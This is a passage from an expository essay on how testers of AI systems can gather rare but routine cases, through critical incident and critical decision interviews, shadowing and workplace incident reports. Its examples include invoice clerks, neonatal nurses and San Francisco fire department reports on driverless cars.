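The tester asks what led up to this. The clerk explains that the elevator firm restarts its invoice numbers every January, and the office had paid another invoice 0047 the year before. The tester then asks what the clerk did. The clerk compared the dates and the engineers' job sheets, saw that the invoices were for two separate visits, entered the new one as "0047-26" and approved it. The firm got its money on time. The clerk thinks a new colleague would have thrown the invoice away as a duplicate and discovered the mistake a month later, when the firm refused to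 come and fix an elevator.

The tester then asks how the clerk would recognize a real duplicate. The clerk says it would have the same date and the same job sheet, and that real duplicates also come in, usually after somebody at the elevator firm has been on vacation. This gives the tester a second case, with the opposite answer.

On the card, the tester writes down the situation (a valid invoice with the same number as one the office has already paid), the action (the worker compared dates and job sheets, then entered the invoice under a distinct number) and the outcome. The case was unusual because a new bill looked like an old one, so a good category is "bills that resemble one already paid", with "supplier reuses numbers" as a subcategory. An analyst in a hurry might choose "technical problems" because the software rejected the invoice, but that would group the case with frozen screens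 and lost passwords. Another card in the same category as the invoice might describe a supplier that resends a paid bill under a new number, which the software accepts.

Whether Tuesday's invoice counts as a critical incident depends on the definition. The clerk's action clearly served the aim of paying each genuine bill once, in full and on time. But it took three minutes, and the clerk would not call it outstandingly effective. If a tester had asked for an outstanding piece of work, the clerk would have described something else.

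### Exceptions that no one thinks worth telling

Interviewers using the technique ask for events in which somebody's action made a difference, but people tend to describe events that felt important. Erga and colleagues told the ambulance workers that it did not matter how critical the mission was, as long as it involved some treatment. Most described critical missions anyway, including cardiac arrests, traffic accidents and a shooting at a nightclub.

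The researchers had also asked for a mission that the worker found "particularly successful", which may have undone the reassurance. The result comes from only twenty people in one line of work, but it suggests that telling workers that ordinary events are welcome isn't enough if the question then asks for a special one.

The dramatic accounts did include plenty of ordinary skill. Workers described agreeing on who would do what during the drive and choosing a quiet place to bring a patient ashore. They also described deliberately departing from protocol to save time, which is mildly encouraging for a tester who worries that workers will hide such departures, although workers may admit to them more easily in a story about a success. An interviewer can start with a dramatic story and ask about its duller parts, but will still miss the missions on which nothing dramatic happened.

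Asking for the last time the normal procedure did not fit avoids part of this problem, because the clerk can pick the event by date and doesn't have to judge its importance. But the most recent exception will usually be one of the more common kinds. To reach the rarer ones, a tester can ask about each step of the procedure. When did an invoice last arrive without a purchase order? When did the order and the delivery record last differ? When did you last have to phone a supplier before you could pay? This way, the tester asks about a step that has gone wrong only once in three years, even if other steps went wrong this week.

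Asking workers about their colleagues may also help. Flanagan's questions are about what "this person" did, and a clerk who sees nothing remarkable in the elevator invoice may remember how neatly a colleague handled another invoice.

Workers can also write incidents down before they forget them. In a project at General Motors that Cucina and Bowling describe, foremen recorded incidents about their employees every day for use in performance appraisals. A field experiment confirmed that daily recording produced more incident reports. It did not test whether the additional reports covered the smoothly handled incidents that a tester wants, but those seem the most likely to be forgotten by the end of the week.

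*Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research* (Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues, 2009) adds to the interview a "wish list" of things that were absent but would have helped. The invoice clerk might wish for a list of suppliers that restart their numbering every year. From this the tester learns that nobody has written such a list and that the clerks work from memory. An AI system that takes over the invoices won't have this information unless somebody writes it down.

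### Errors of memory and storytelling

The technique depends on people remembering events accurately and reporting them truthfully. Gremler notes that people can forget an event or reinterpret it while describing it, and that some aren't used to telling a complete story or won't take the time.

Flanagan judged the accuracy of an account by its detail. As Woolsey explains it, full and precise details suggest that the information is accurate, while vagueness suggests that some of it may be wrong. This is a reasonable way to weed out vague accounts but a weak reason to trust detailed ones. A clerk who has told the elevator story many times will tell it fluently, perhaps with details from another supplier mixed in. Details added in hindsight can also be just as precise as remembered ones.

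Recent events are safer, and Woolsey originally meant to accept only incidents from the past year. Pilot interviews showed that important moments in a friendship were often much older and that people still recalled them clearly, so Woolsey dropped the limit. Erga and colleagues encouraged workers to choose recent missions, but a few chose older ones that had made a strong impression on them. In most collections, the older incidents are probably the more memorable ones, because people forget routine work, such as handling an invoice, within months.

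How much people tell also depends on who is listening. In an experiment reported by Burns, Williams and Maxham (2000) in *Narrative text biases attending the critical incidents technique*, people disclosed more to friends than to strangers and more about topics that involved them deeply. Women disclosed more than men. The experiment concerned consumers, and saying more about an experience isn't the same as reporting more cases. But if office workers behave similarly, a consultant they have never met will hear less than a colleague would, and the most talkative clerks will have a disproportionate influence on the test suite. A colleague, however, knows the work too well to ask about the obvious. Erga made a point of telling the ambulance workers that the interviewer had no experience of their services, which gives people a reason to explain things.

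Butterfield and colleagues use nine "credibility checks" in their enhanced version of the technique. They record the interviews, and an expert in the method listens to every third or fourth recording for leading questions. A second person independently picks out the incidents in a quarter of the transcripts. Another person sorts a quarter of the incidents into the categories, with a target of 80% agreement. The researchers log each new category to see when new ones stop appearing, and calculate what share of participants contributed to each category. In a second interview, participants review their own incidents and the categories, and have the final say on whether an incident belongs in the results. At least two experts in the subject then say whether the categories are useful, whether any are surprising and whether anything is missing. The researchers also state their assumptions and compare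 both the assumptions and the categories with the published literature.

Most of these checks guard against a researcher misunderstanding or distorting what people said. None of them compares the account with the event, and a participant who misremembered something in the first interview may well approve it in the second. A tester in an accounts office therefore still needs the dated papers to check what happened. If the clerk is right about the elevator firm, the files will contain two invoices numbered 0047 with different dates and different job sheets.

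Copying the participation check would harm a test built from rare cases. Butterfield and colleagues follow an earlier standard under which a category needs incidents from at least 25% of participants, and they consider merging categories that fall short. This is sensible for counselors who want to know what helps most people. But if only two clerks in an office of fifty handle merged-firm invoices, at most 4% of the clerks can report one from their own work, and the category would never qualify. In the example Butterfield and colleagues give, no new categories appeared after the fifth of 20 interviews, and one of the final ten, "Self-care", was a merger of several smaller categories.

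Asking the experts what is missing is more useful, particularly if they are practitioners too. If an experienced clerk reads the list of categories and asks where the credit notes are, the interviewers know to ask about credit notes next. Neither the list nor the files will show what a clerk noticed first or which explanation the clerk ruled out. To learn that, an interviewer may have to go over the same event several times.

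## The critical decision method and cognitive task analysis

The critical decision method is an interview that goes over one difficult event several times to recover the cues and choices in it. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of Flanagan's critical incident technique that adds questions about what a person noticed and what made a situation look typical. An interviewer may spend two hours on a single event.

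Fire commanders are hard to interview about their decisions because they rarely weigh one option against another. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how an experienced commander recognizes a fire as a familiar kind and thinks of the usual response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response, and considers another only if the first looks unworkable. An interviewer who asks about the pros and cons of each option is therefore asking about a comparison the commander usually didn't make. Asking what made the fire look familiar is more useful, but Klein and MacGregor found these cues hard to obtain because people recognize things with little conscious thought. Commanders who had more time to deliberate could name their cues more easily.

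Klein's company later interviewed paramedics, tank platoon leaders and design engineers. Laura Militello, who joined it in 1991, recalls interviewing fighter pilots about dogfights and women who ran households about laundry stains. In one project, a sponsor wanted to know whether software could take over the work of some data analysts. After reading short case studies from the interviews, the sponsor understood what the work required and abandoned the project.

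Militello (2026) reviews three decades of this work in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* and calls the critical decision method the best-established form of cognitive task analysis. The interviews that showed how much surgeons leave out when they teach are another form of it.

### Four passes over one event

Hoffman, Crandall and Shadbolt (1998) describe the method in *Use of the critical decision method to elicit expert knowledge* as going back over an event in multiple passes, guided by probe questions. The details vary by project, but an interview with a bus driver might go as follows.

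First, the driver and the interviewer choose an event. Klein and MacGregor look for mistakes and for events in which someone less experienced might have failed. They prefer events from the past three months, although they found that people remembered vivid incidents well after a year or more. The driver picks an event from last Thursday, when a flagger waved the bus through a red light, and tells the whole story: "They were digging up Mill Road, the guy waved, I went." The interviewer doesn't interrupt. Klein and MacGregor found that hearing the full account first made the interviewer a listener rather than an interrogator, and that people cooperated better.

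In the second pass, the interviewer and the driver build a timeline and usually draw a map. The driver stopped at the red light behind a van. The flagger had his back to the bus, then turned and waved. The van went. The bus stayed for three or four seconds, a truck on the cross street stopped, and then the bus went. The interviewer reads this back and asks for corrections. The driver's first telling left out the pause, which is the most interesting part of the story.

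In the third pass, the interviewer stops at each point where the driver's understanding changed or where the driver could have done something else. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides probes such as "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" The driver answers that it was the truck's front wheels. Klein and MacGregor also ask what a less experienced person would have done and whether the event resembled an earlier one. The bus driver says a less experienced driver would have followed the van, and remembers a flagger who was waving at the next lane. In Klein and MacGregor's own study, a fire commander had ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when its supports burned away.

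In the fourth pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor found it especially useful to ask what might have happened if the person had not acted. The answers showed what the firefighters had been expecting, and so why they had acted. The bus driver says that if the bus had stayed at the light, the cars behind would have started pulling around it into the roadworks.

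### Variants from "what if" answers

The fourth pass is probably the most productive for a tester. Each answer gives another version of the scene with one thing changed, along with the driver's view of what the bus should do.

| What if... | The driver's answer | Variant for testing |
|---|---|---|
| it had been raining? | "Same thing, just slower." | Same scene in rain. The bus should go. |
| the flagger had been looking at the car beside you? | "I'd wait till he looked at me." | A wave meant for the next lane. The bus should wait. |
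| the truck had kept rolling? | "Then I don't care who's waving." | Cross traffic still moving. The bus should wait. |
| your light had been green and he'd held up his palm? | "I stop." | Green light, raised palm. The bus should stop. |
| he'd had no vest and no sign? | "Depends. Some of the others would go." | None until drivers agree. |

The original scene alone is a weak test because a system that obeys every wave would pass it. That system fails when the wave is for the next lane or the truck is still moving. A system that obeys only the traffic light fails the original scene and the versions with rain and with the raised palm. The rain doesn't change the driver's decision, but it is worth including because it might change the system's.

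The answers in the table are less reliable than the story they came from. The driver remembers what happened on Thursday but may only be guessing about the truck that kept rolling. The interviewer should follow each answer with "Has that ever happened to you?" If it has, the driver can describe that second event, and the variant is based on experience. If it hasn't, the tester should ask other drivers about the variant before using it. Otherwise the suite fills with the driver's opinions about situations that nobody has handled.

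### What neonatal nurses notice

The best-known use of the method outside firefighting is with nurses in neonatal intensive care, who look after premature and very sick newborns. These babies can become dangerously ill within hours, and the first signs are slight. In a 1993 study, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter compared critical decision interviews with other interviews of these nurses and produced a guide to the early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of the signs were not in the medical and nursing literature of the time.

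The project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a plan to have experienced and novice nurses evaluate the results. Militello's review reports that a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. This is a reasonable check that the interviewers understood what the nurses told them, but a weaker check that the signs indicate sepsis, because nurses who learned the job the same way could share the same mistaken beliefs.

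A stronger check compares signs with outcomes. In *Early Diagnosis of Late-Onset Neonatal Sepsis Using a Sepsis Prediction Score*, Sofouli, Tsintoni and colleagues (2023) went through the files of 120 newborns with suspected sepsis to find which signs went with a positive blood culture. These included unstable temperature, a low platelet count and a drop of more than 20% in how much the baby fed. They combined the signs into a score and tested it on another 145 newborns. But a study of old files can test only what somebody wrote down. If a nurse was worried because the baby "looked wrong" but recorded only the temperature, the file can't show whether the worry predicted sepsis.

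Until someone has compared a sign with patients' outcomes, a tester should be careful about what they claim in a test case based on it. Interviews can support the claim that an experienced nurse would call the doctor, but they can't establish that the baby has sepsis.

In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied a different illness, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which an infection kills part of the bowel. It affected between 1% and 7.7% of babies admitted to neonatal intensive care and killed 20% to 40% of those who had it. The early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system, and nearly all of them appear at some point in babies without the disease.

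Militello recruited 19 nurses from three hospitals. Managers had named 14 of them as experts in assessing patients. These 14 each had at least five years in neonatal intensive care and averaged ten, while the other five nurses averaged two. Each interview lasted 90 minutes to two hours. The nurse first described a baby in whom she or he had correctly suspected the disease. After the timeline and the probes, the interviewer asked for a case in which the nurse's hunch was wrong, and one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or attributed them to another problem.

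The accounts contained 117 points at which a nurse's assessment of the baby changed, an average of 3.8 per incident, which implies about 31 incidents. Militello recorded the signs the nurse mentioned at each point, how worried the nurse was and what the nurse did. Nursing textbooks typically listed the signs without separating early from late ones. The nurses' accounts yielded something closer to a set of rules:

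| What the nurse finds | Examples | What an experienced nurse does |
|---|---|---|
| One or two early bowel signs | Swelling belly, milk left in the stomach, hidden blood in the stool | Starts to suspect the disease and looks for more signs |
| Two or more early bowel signs, with signs of infection | Change of color, change in activity, more pauses in breathing, "look of the baby" | Usually tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that they can stop feeding the baby |
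| Any late bowel sign | Hard or discolored belly, no bowel sounds, visible blood in the stool | Calls the doctor at once |

Before applying these rules, an experienced nurse searches the baby's chart for another explanation of the sign, so a test case needs to include the chart as well as the swollen belly. Each of the three rows could become a test case, and the wrong hunches could supply cases in which the right response is to keep watching. Without those cases, a system could pass by calling the doctor every time.

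Two people independently coded 24 of the 117 points, and one person then coded the rest. Militello measured agreement on the 24 with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was about 0.81 for the signs and 0.82 for the level of worry, but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions. A tester would turn the actions into expected responses, and should therefore go back to the transcripts rather than rely on the codes.

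The counts also need careful interpretation. Nurses mentioned a swelling belly at 45% of the points at the second level of worry but only 19% of those at the fourth and highest. The swelling had presumably not gone down, but by then the nurses had more serious signs to describe. The percentages measure what nurses mention. They can't show how often a swelling belly means disease, because every incident began with a suspicion or a sick baby.

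Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses, and suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the strategies. The less experienced group had only five nurses, so the study could also have missed a real difference. If Militello's explanation is right, the strategies are ordinary ones that testers can collect without finding the most senior nurses.

### Later work on sepsis

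Researchers still use the method to study sepsis, now mainly to build training. Militello's review describes a project at a children's hospital that turned incidents from the interviews into exercises for a simulation center, and reports that the training improved sepsis recognition and patient outcomes. This suggests that interviews can supply realistic cases in enough detail to act out. It doesn't show that every case was right, because a course can help doctors even if some of its exercises are flawed.

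Saravanan, Jones and colleagues (2026) combined critical decision method interviews with a Delphi survey to plan sepsis training for nursing students, in *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*. In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and answer again, until they agree or their answers stop changing. The interviews provided the simulation scenarios and a model of how nurses recognize sepsis in adults. Leaders in sepsis care answered the survey, which covered what the course should contain and how to teach it.

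A tester could copy this division of labor but should use the survey to seek agreement on the right response in each scenario, rather than on the curriculum as Saravanan and colleagues did. The tester also shouldn't let the panel vote on which cases to keep, because most members may never have met a rare case and could vote it out for that reason.

### Hindsight, leading questions and drama

Hindsight affects which signs people remember, as well as how they describe them. A nurse will remember a baby's swelling belly as a warning if the baby fell ill, but may not remember the same swelling in a baby who was fine the next day. It helps to ask about wrong hunches and missed cases, as Militello did, and to check the timeline against the chart. Militello's review cites a study in which people reported their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. This is evidence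 that they weren't making up details as they went, but people can also repeat a mistaken account consistently.

The probes can suggest answers to the people being interviewed. One of Hoffman's questions is "Did you make a spatial picture in your head?" An obliging worker who had no such picture may well say yes. Klein and MacGregor designed their probes around their theory of how commanders decide, along with the rival theory that people compare options. If the answers fit their theory, that may be partly because of the questions. The bus driver's interviewer can avoid a smaller version of this problem by asking "What were you looking at?" instead of "How did you know the wave was meant for you?", which assumes that the driver knew.

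Studies of this kind also tend to be small, because each interview takes so long. *Understanding complex clinical reasoning in infectious diseases* is based on interviews with ten specialists, each about one recent complex case. Interviewing nineteen nurses for two hours each would take 38 hours, before transcription. One nurse is enough to show that a kind of case exists, but a tester has to ask others to learn whether that nurse's response is typical. Those interviews need not take two hours each.

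The choice of event is probably the most serious problem for collecting rare but routine cases. *Understanding Clinician Macrocognition*, a study of doctors who treat children with congenital heart disease, describes the method as a way to learn from "challenging and atypical complex situations". Klein and MacGregor's guide for fire officers suggests events with unusual risk to life. The Norwegian ambulance workers told mostly dramatic stories even without such a prompt, so undramatic cases are likely to go unmentioned.

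*The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 80 studies of how clinicians make decisions. The critical decision method was the most common technique. Sixty-four of the studies dealt with routine or typical events, 13 with challenging ones and only three with rare events or anomalies. So the literature mostly covers standard procedures, even though the method's instructions steer researchers toward dramatic events, and neither leads to cases that are rare but undramatic.

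The method can also be used on undramatic incidents. A tester could use only Klein and MacGregor's other criterion, that someone with less experience might have failed, which fits the nurse with the two surnames quite well. Hoffman's short version, the "recent case walkthrough", avoids the choice by asking for the most recent problem. It keeps the timeline, the corrections and the probes, and Hoffman recommends it mainly for learning about a job and getting on good terms with the people who do it. But asking about the latest exception will mostly turn up the more common kinds.

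### A cheaper version

The US Navy wanted methods that its course designers could use without long training in interviewing. *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (Militello, Hutton and colleagues, 1997) describes the result, three interviews that people can use together or separately.

The first is the task diagram, for which the interviewer asks a worker to break the job into three to six steps and say which take the most skill. An invoice clerk might name five steps and say that matching the invoice to the order takes the most skill. According to Militello's review, the diagram takes 20 minutes or less. It can replace some of the reading and preliminary conversations that otherwise take up to several weeks.

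The second is the knowledge audit, which the team designed to fit into an hour. The interviewer asks for short examples of different kinds of skill rather than exploring one incident in depth. These skills include noticing that something is missing, improvising, and distrusting the equipment. For each example, the interviewer asks what cues the worker used and why a beginner would find it hard. A fire officer described searching a row of offices after an explosion. Beginners learn to start at the source of the blast and work outward, but the officer starts where people are most likely to be and uses the safety sheets for stored chemicals to work out where another explosion might happen. In another example, partners searching in smoke both stop, hold their breath and listen, because beginners can mistake their own breathing for a victim's.

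Hoffman's version of the audit includes a question well suited to testers of AI systems, about times when "the data or the equipment pointed in one direction" and the worker's judgment pointed in another. A clerk might answer by describing the elevator firm's invoice that the accounting software wrongly rejected as a duplicate.

The third is the simulation interview. The worker goes through a scenario, on paper if necessary, and then explains their main judgments, the cues behind them and the mistakes a beginner would make. Militello and colleagues found, to their surprise, that realism didn't matter much as long as the scenario was challenging. Because several workers can go through the same scenario, the interviewer can see where they disagree and where more than one response is acceptable. A tester needs to know this before marking an answer wrong. But somebody has to supply the scenario,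 so a tester can't use the simulation interview to discover a case they have never heard of.

To evaluate the three techniques, the team trained 23 graduate students who had never done this kind of work, in an introductory workshop of about two hours and another of about six. Twelve then interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed Navy electronic warfare technicians. Experts in the two jobs and cognitive psychologists rated the materials the students produced. According to Militello's review, the students had elicited relevant and accurate information about how people think on the job. The review gives no figure for how much better they did than students who interviewed without the techniques. The study supports the claim that beginners can do useful interviews after a day's training, but not that the interviews were useful because of the training.

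Some Navy instructors disliked the idea because they thought sailors could learn such skills only aboard ship, and they feared that writing the skills down would produce a list of procedures that left out what mattered. A test suite could have the same problem. A test case based on "Both partners hold their breath" is better if the system has to work out whose breathing is audible than if it can pass by repeating the phrase.

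Militello and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge audit gives less detail than the critical decision method and less sense of how an event unfolded. The two methods would work well together for building a test suite. Asking ten clerks for short examples, for an hour each, could turn up dozens of candidate cases. The tester could then save the two-hour critical decision interviews for cases in which the order of events matters or the clerk can't explain how they noticed the problem.

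### Watching people work

Shadowing means following practitioners through ordinary shifts, watching what they do and asking about it in quiet moments. It can reveal things that practitioners wouldn't mention in an interview because they don't think of them as events. Swaby and colleagues found that 73 of the 80 clinical studies used interviews and only 27 used observation.

Some of what workers know would look odd in a manual. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of a downtown building were visible. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, planes wouldn't take off until after lunch. The forecaster told an interviewer about this, but another forecaster might not have thought to mention it. Anyone sitting nearby would have seen the forecaster go to the window and could have asked why.

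An observer can also see that two workplaces handle the same case differently, which staff who have worked in only one can't report. *Unsettling Settled Knowing* describes a study of two Canadian neonatal intensive care units that merged. The researchers shadowed, observed and interviewed staff for seven months before the merger and 17 months after. The two groups at first agreed to keep their different practices, but couldn't sustain this. A tester who had interviewed nurses from only one unit could easily have mistaken its habits for the usual way to do the job.

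Few testers have two years to spend, and shadowing is a slow way to collect rare cases. Under the earlier assumptions, an observer who spent a week with an invoice clerk would have only a 0.5% chance of seeing an invoice for a merged firm.

The observer would, however, see the clerk check about a hundred invoices. Suppose the clerk glances at the firm's name on every invoice before looking at the amount. Nothing is wrong with any of the names that week, and the clerk wouldn't think to mention the glance in an interview. But people often keep doing a check because it once caught a problem. The observer can ask, "When did that last catch a problem?" and the clerk may remember the merged firm.

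## Reports that workers file on the job

Many employers already have clerks, nurses and drivers write a report when something goes wrong. A tester can use these reports as a second source of rare cases, including those that happen when no observer is present.

The main advantage of these reports is that workers write them soon after the event. A fire officer who writes up a call the same night can give the minute, the street corner and the license plate, most of which an interviewer could not get a year later. But nobody reads the report back to the officer and asks what they noticed, so it usually lacks the cues that the critical decision method recovers.

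Workers answer interview questions because somebody asked, but they file reports because a rule requires it, because something annoyed or frightened them, or because the report protects them. A clerk who sorted out the elevator firm's invoice in three minutes won't spend ten more filling in a form about it. Reports are therefore likely to miss even more of the smoothly handled cases than interviews do, and to overrepresent whatever got in the workers' way.

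### Confidentiality and under-reporting

The best-known system of this kind is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of things that went wrong or nearly did. Because the reports go to NASA, people can describe their own mistakes to an agency that has no power to punish them. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended license, although this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

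NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the reports and can phone the reporter if something is unclear. They then remove the names and code the event by details such as the phase of flight, who noticed the problem and what contributed to it. Because the names are gone, a tester who finds a promising report in the public database can't ask the pilot "what if" questions. The protection also gives pilots a good reason to report flying at the wrong altitude, but no reason to report an odd instruction that they handled well.

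Hospital reporting systems can miss most of the events that harm patients. In January 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared events that had harmed Medicare patients with the hospitals' own incident reports. The reports covered about 14% of the events. Staff had not thought of most of the missed events as something to report. A report is probably even less likely when nobody is harmed, such as when a nurse spots the wrong first name on a wristband.

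### The San Francisco fire reports

In April 2022, San Francisco fire crews began filing reports about driverless cars that interfered with their work. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, counted 55 reports by August 8, 2023. The cars belonged to Waymo and Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company.

An officer filing an *Unusual Occurrence* report at the San Francisco Fire Department gives the date, the incident number and a numbered account of what happened, usually in under 200 words. A log below this lists the chiefs who read the report and their comments. In June 2023, the department introduced a form called "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", with separate boxes for the company, the number of cars, the license plates, whether the crew contacted the company and how long it took to respond.

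The first report describes a fire engine on its way to a fire at 4:06 a.m. on April 5, 2022. A garbage truck had stopped in the engine's lane. The engine's driver would normally have gone around it, but a Cruise car with nobody in it came the other way and stopped beside the truck. The engine could not get past until the garbage collector ran back and moved the truck.

A tester can take a situation from a report like this by leaving out what the car did and keeping what it faced. Five of the reports give the following:

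| What the crew reported | Situation for a test | What the crew needed |
|---|---|---|
| A car stopped beside a garbage truck and blocked an engine | A stopped truck fills one lane as a siren approaches | The other lane kept clear |
| A car stopped at fire hoses full of water, then drove over them | Hoses lie across the street at a fire | The car to stay off the hoses |
| Two cars drove through caution tape and caught a fallen trolley wire | Tape and boards close a street, with no officer present | The car to take another street |
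| A car tried to drive around people who were stopping traffic | A ladder truck backs into its station | The car to wait until the truck is in |
| A car stopped about six feet behind a ladder truck | A ladder truck stands outside a building with an alarm | Room to pull ladders out of the back |

The department's own grouping is broader. *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), slides for a meeting with the state regulator, divides the interference into five types, such as blocking the way to an emergency and intruding on fire operations. These types helped the chiefs explain the problem to the regulator. But a tester who worked only from them could put the hoses and the caution tape under one type and test just one of them.

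Some reports include the ordinary way of handling the case. On June 6, 2023, two Cruise cars met head-on in the one open lane beside a fire engine, and both froze. The officer who wrote the report suggested that the company program its cars to go around the block, as most people do at an emergency. The report begins "Sorry for late notice" because the officer wrote it six days later, having forgotten about the cars while dealing with a building alarm and a broken sprinkler.

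A single report can also leave out what made a case interesting. Two officers described the same hose drill outside Station 14 on April 14, 2023. One wrote that a car "traveled past a hoseline in operation". The other wrote that the car stopped at the traffic cones, then drove into the work area anyway and through the stream of water. A tester with only the first report would have written a much easier test case.

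The chiefs' comments sometimes include a question an interviewer would have asked. After the car tried to get around the people stopping traffic for the ladder truck, a chief asked whether the truck's lights had been on. A tester could write two variants of the case, one with the lights on and one with them off. Anyone building a test suite from reports could ask such questions systematically by phoning the officer within a few days.

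Workers also draw conclusions in their reports that they can't check. On August 14, 2023, an ambulance crew treated a pedestrian with fatal injuries while two stopped Cruise cars blocked the open lanes. The crew wrote that the delay, "no matter how minimal", had contributed to the poor outcome. Two days after the event, the department was still trying to find out how long the cars had stood there and held up the ambulance. The report is weak evidence about why the patient died, but it is good evidence that the situation occurred, and that situation belongs in a test suite however long the delay was.

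### Knowledge of the work and knowledge of the machine

Testers could have learned much of what these reports contain before any driverless car reached San Francisco. They could have learned from an hour's interview with a firefighter that ladders come out of the back of the truck. Nicholson and colleagues point out that California's vehicle code already bars drivers from running over a fire hose and from stopping within 15 feet of a fire station driveway.

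A chief who commented on the first report had "long envisioned" another case. Two self-driving cars are waiting side by side at a red light when a fire engine comes up behind them with its siren on, and neither car will enter the junction to let it through. An interviewer who asked this chief a few "what if" questions in 2021 would probably have gotten this test case.

Crews learned other things only by dealing with the cars. On June 15, 2023, a Waymo car stopped on a freeway when a fire engine approached with its warning lights on, and the crew switched the lights off to get the car moving. On August 21, a Cruise car stood in front of a fire station and trapped a truck that had been called to an alarm. The car drove away after the crew turned off all the truck's lights. Ten days earlier, turning off the lights had failed, and the truck had to drive over a row of construction cones to get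 past. Crews also tried wheel chocks, and one put a traffic cone on a car's hood and left it there until a person came to move the car.

No firefighter could have told an interviewer in 2019 that a driverless car might fail to move because the truck it was blocking had its lights on. Crews learned this on the street, where the delays affected people waiting for help. The failure suggests a useful test case, in which an emergency vehicle with its lights on needs the space where the car is standing. Trucks often leave the station with their lights on, so this situation is part of the crews' ordinary work, and the car's failure gives testers a reason to give it high priority.

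The city wanted firefighters to take part in testing, and Nicholson and colleagues asked that emergency responders evaluate any improvements in how the cars react to sirens, caution tape and people directing traffic. According to Waymo's slides for the same meeting, feedback from responders had already led to new features, such as a QR code for reaching the company quickly. Using feedback to change the product is different from using it to build test cases.

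### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, states that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, not cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites Waymo's own figures of 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of about two stops per car. Waymo reported that 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on, but according to SFCTA, people had to move cars in person at least 63 times.

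One Waymo car blocked traffic outside the burning substation, and another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked an engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told the companies to keep their cars out of the area. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline, most of it on hold.

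SFMTA found only 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight. Most came from residents who called the city's 311 line, and just three came from bus and tram operators. Traffic controllers told the agency about more cases orally, but staff had put running the service ahead of filing reports. Written reports are therefore most likely to be missing on the days with the most problems, so a tester studying such days should interview staff in the following week.

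Before the power cut, a bus driver could have described how drivers take turns at a dark junction. At the hearing that SFCTA describes, Waymo explained that a surge of requests from its cars for remote assistance had slowed its responses. Human drivers don't phone an office when a traffic light goes out, so asking them wouldn't have revealed this problem. Testing one car at one dark junction wouldn't have either, because the delay appears only when hundreds of cars ask for help at once.

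Emergency call center managers know about surges, since theirs received 3,978 calls that day against an average of 2,785. SFMTA wants the state to make companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, in discussion exercises and, if an agency asks, on the road. It notes that planners often base such exercises on reviews of past events. This is the clearest proposal in the San Francisco cases for turning records into tests, although it would test the company's whole operation, including the hotline. The city would need to know where the cars stopped and for how long, and Waymo treats that information as confidential.

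### Construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and two groups of events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where people were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving, decided on a recall on June 8, and finished updating the software on June 29. Its November recall about officers who direct traffic also concerned closed freeway lanes.

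Highway workers know how they close a ramp and could describe a half-finished closure, when the signs are up but the cones aren't. A tester could have collected that description at any time. In August 2023, Nicholson and colleagues were already asking for cars that were better at perceiving caution tape, cones and wires. They were talking about city streets, so their request doesn't show that anyone foresaw the freeway cases.

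Waymo could have had tests for construction zones before the May events. A car can pass hundreds of test cases with cones and still fail when something else is happening at the same time. This is consistent with Waymo's account, which attributes the events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. A highway worker can describe the cones and the other hazards, but only Waymo could find out how its software prioritizes them.

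### Who reported the school bus violations

Waymo's own monitoring detected the earliest school bus case now known to result from the 2025 software fault, a September 22 incident. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta on the same date, which prompted its investigation, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

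The Austin school district then documented 19 incidents in a letter and asked Waymo to stop driving when children were being picked up and dropped off, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. The Robot Report adds that five of the incidents came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem.

The district's evidence was stronger than most incident reports because some of its buses film the traffic. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus with cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. With these cameras, a driver watching children cross doesn't have to note a license plate or remember to fill in a form afterwards.

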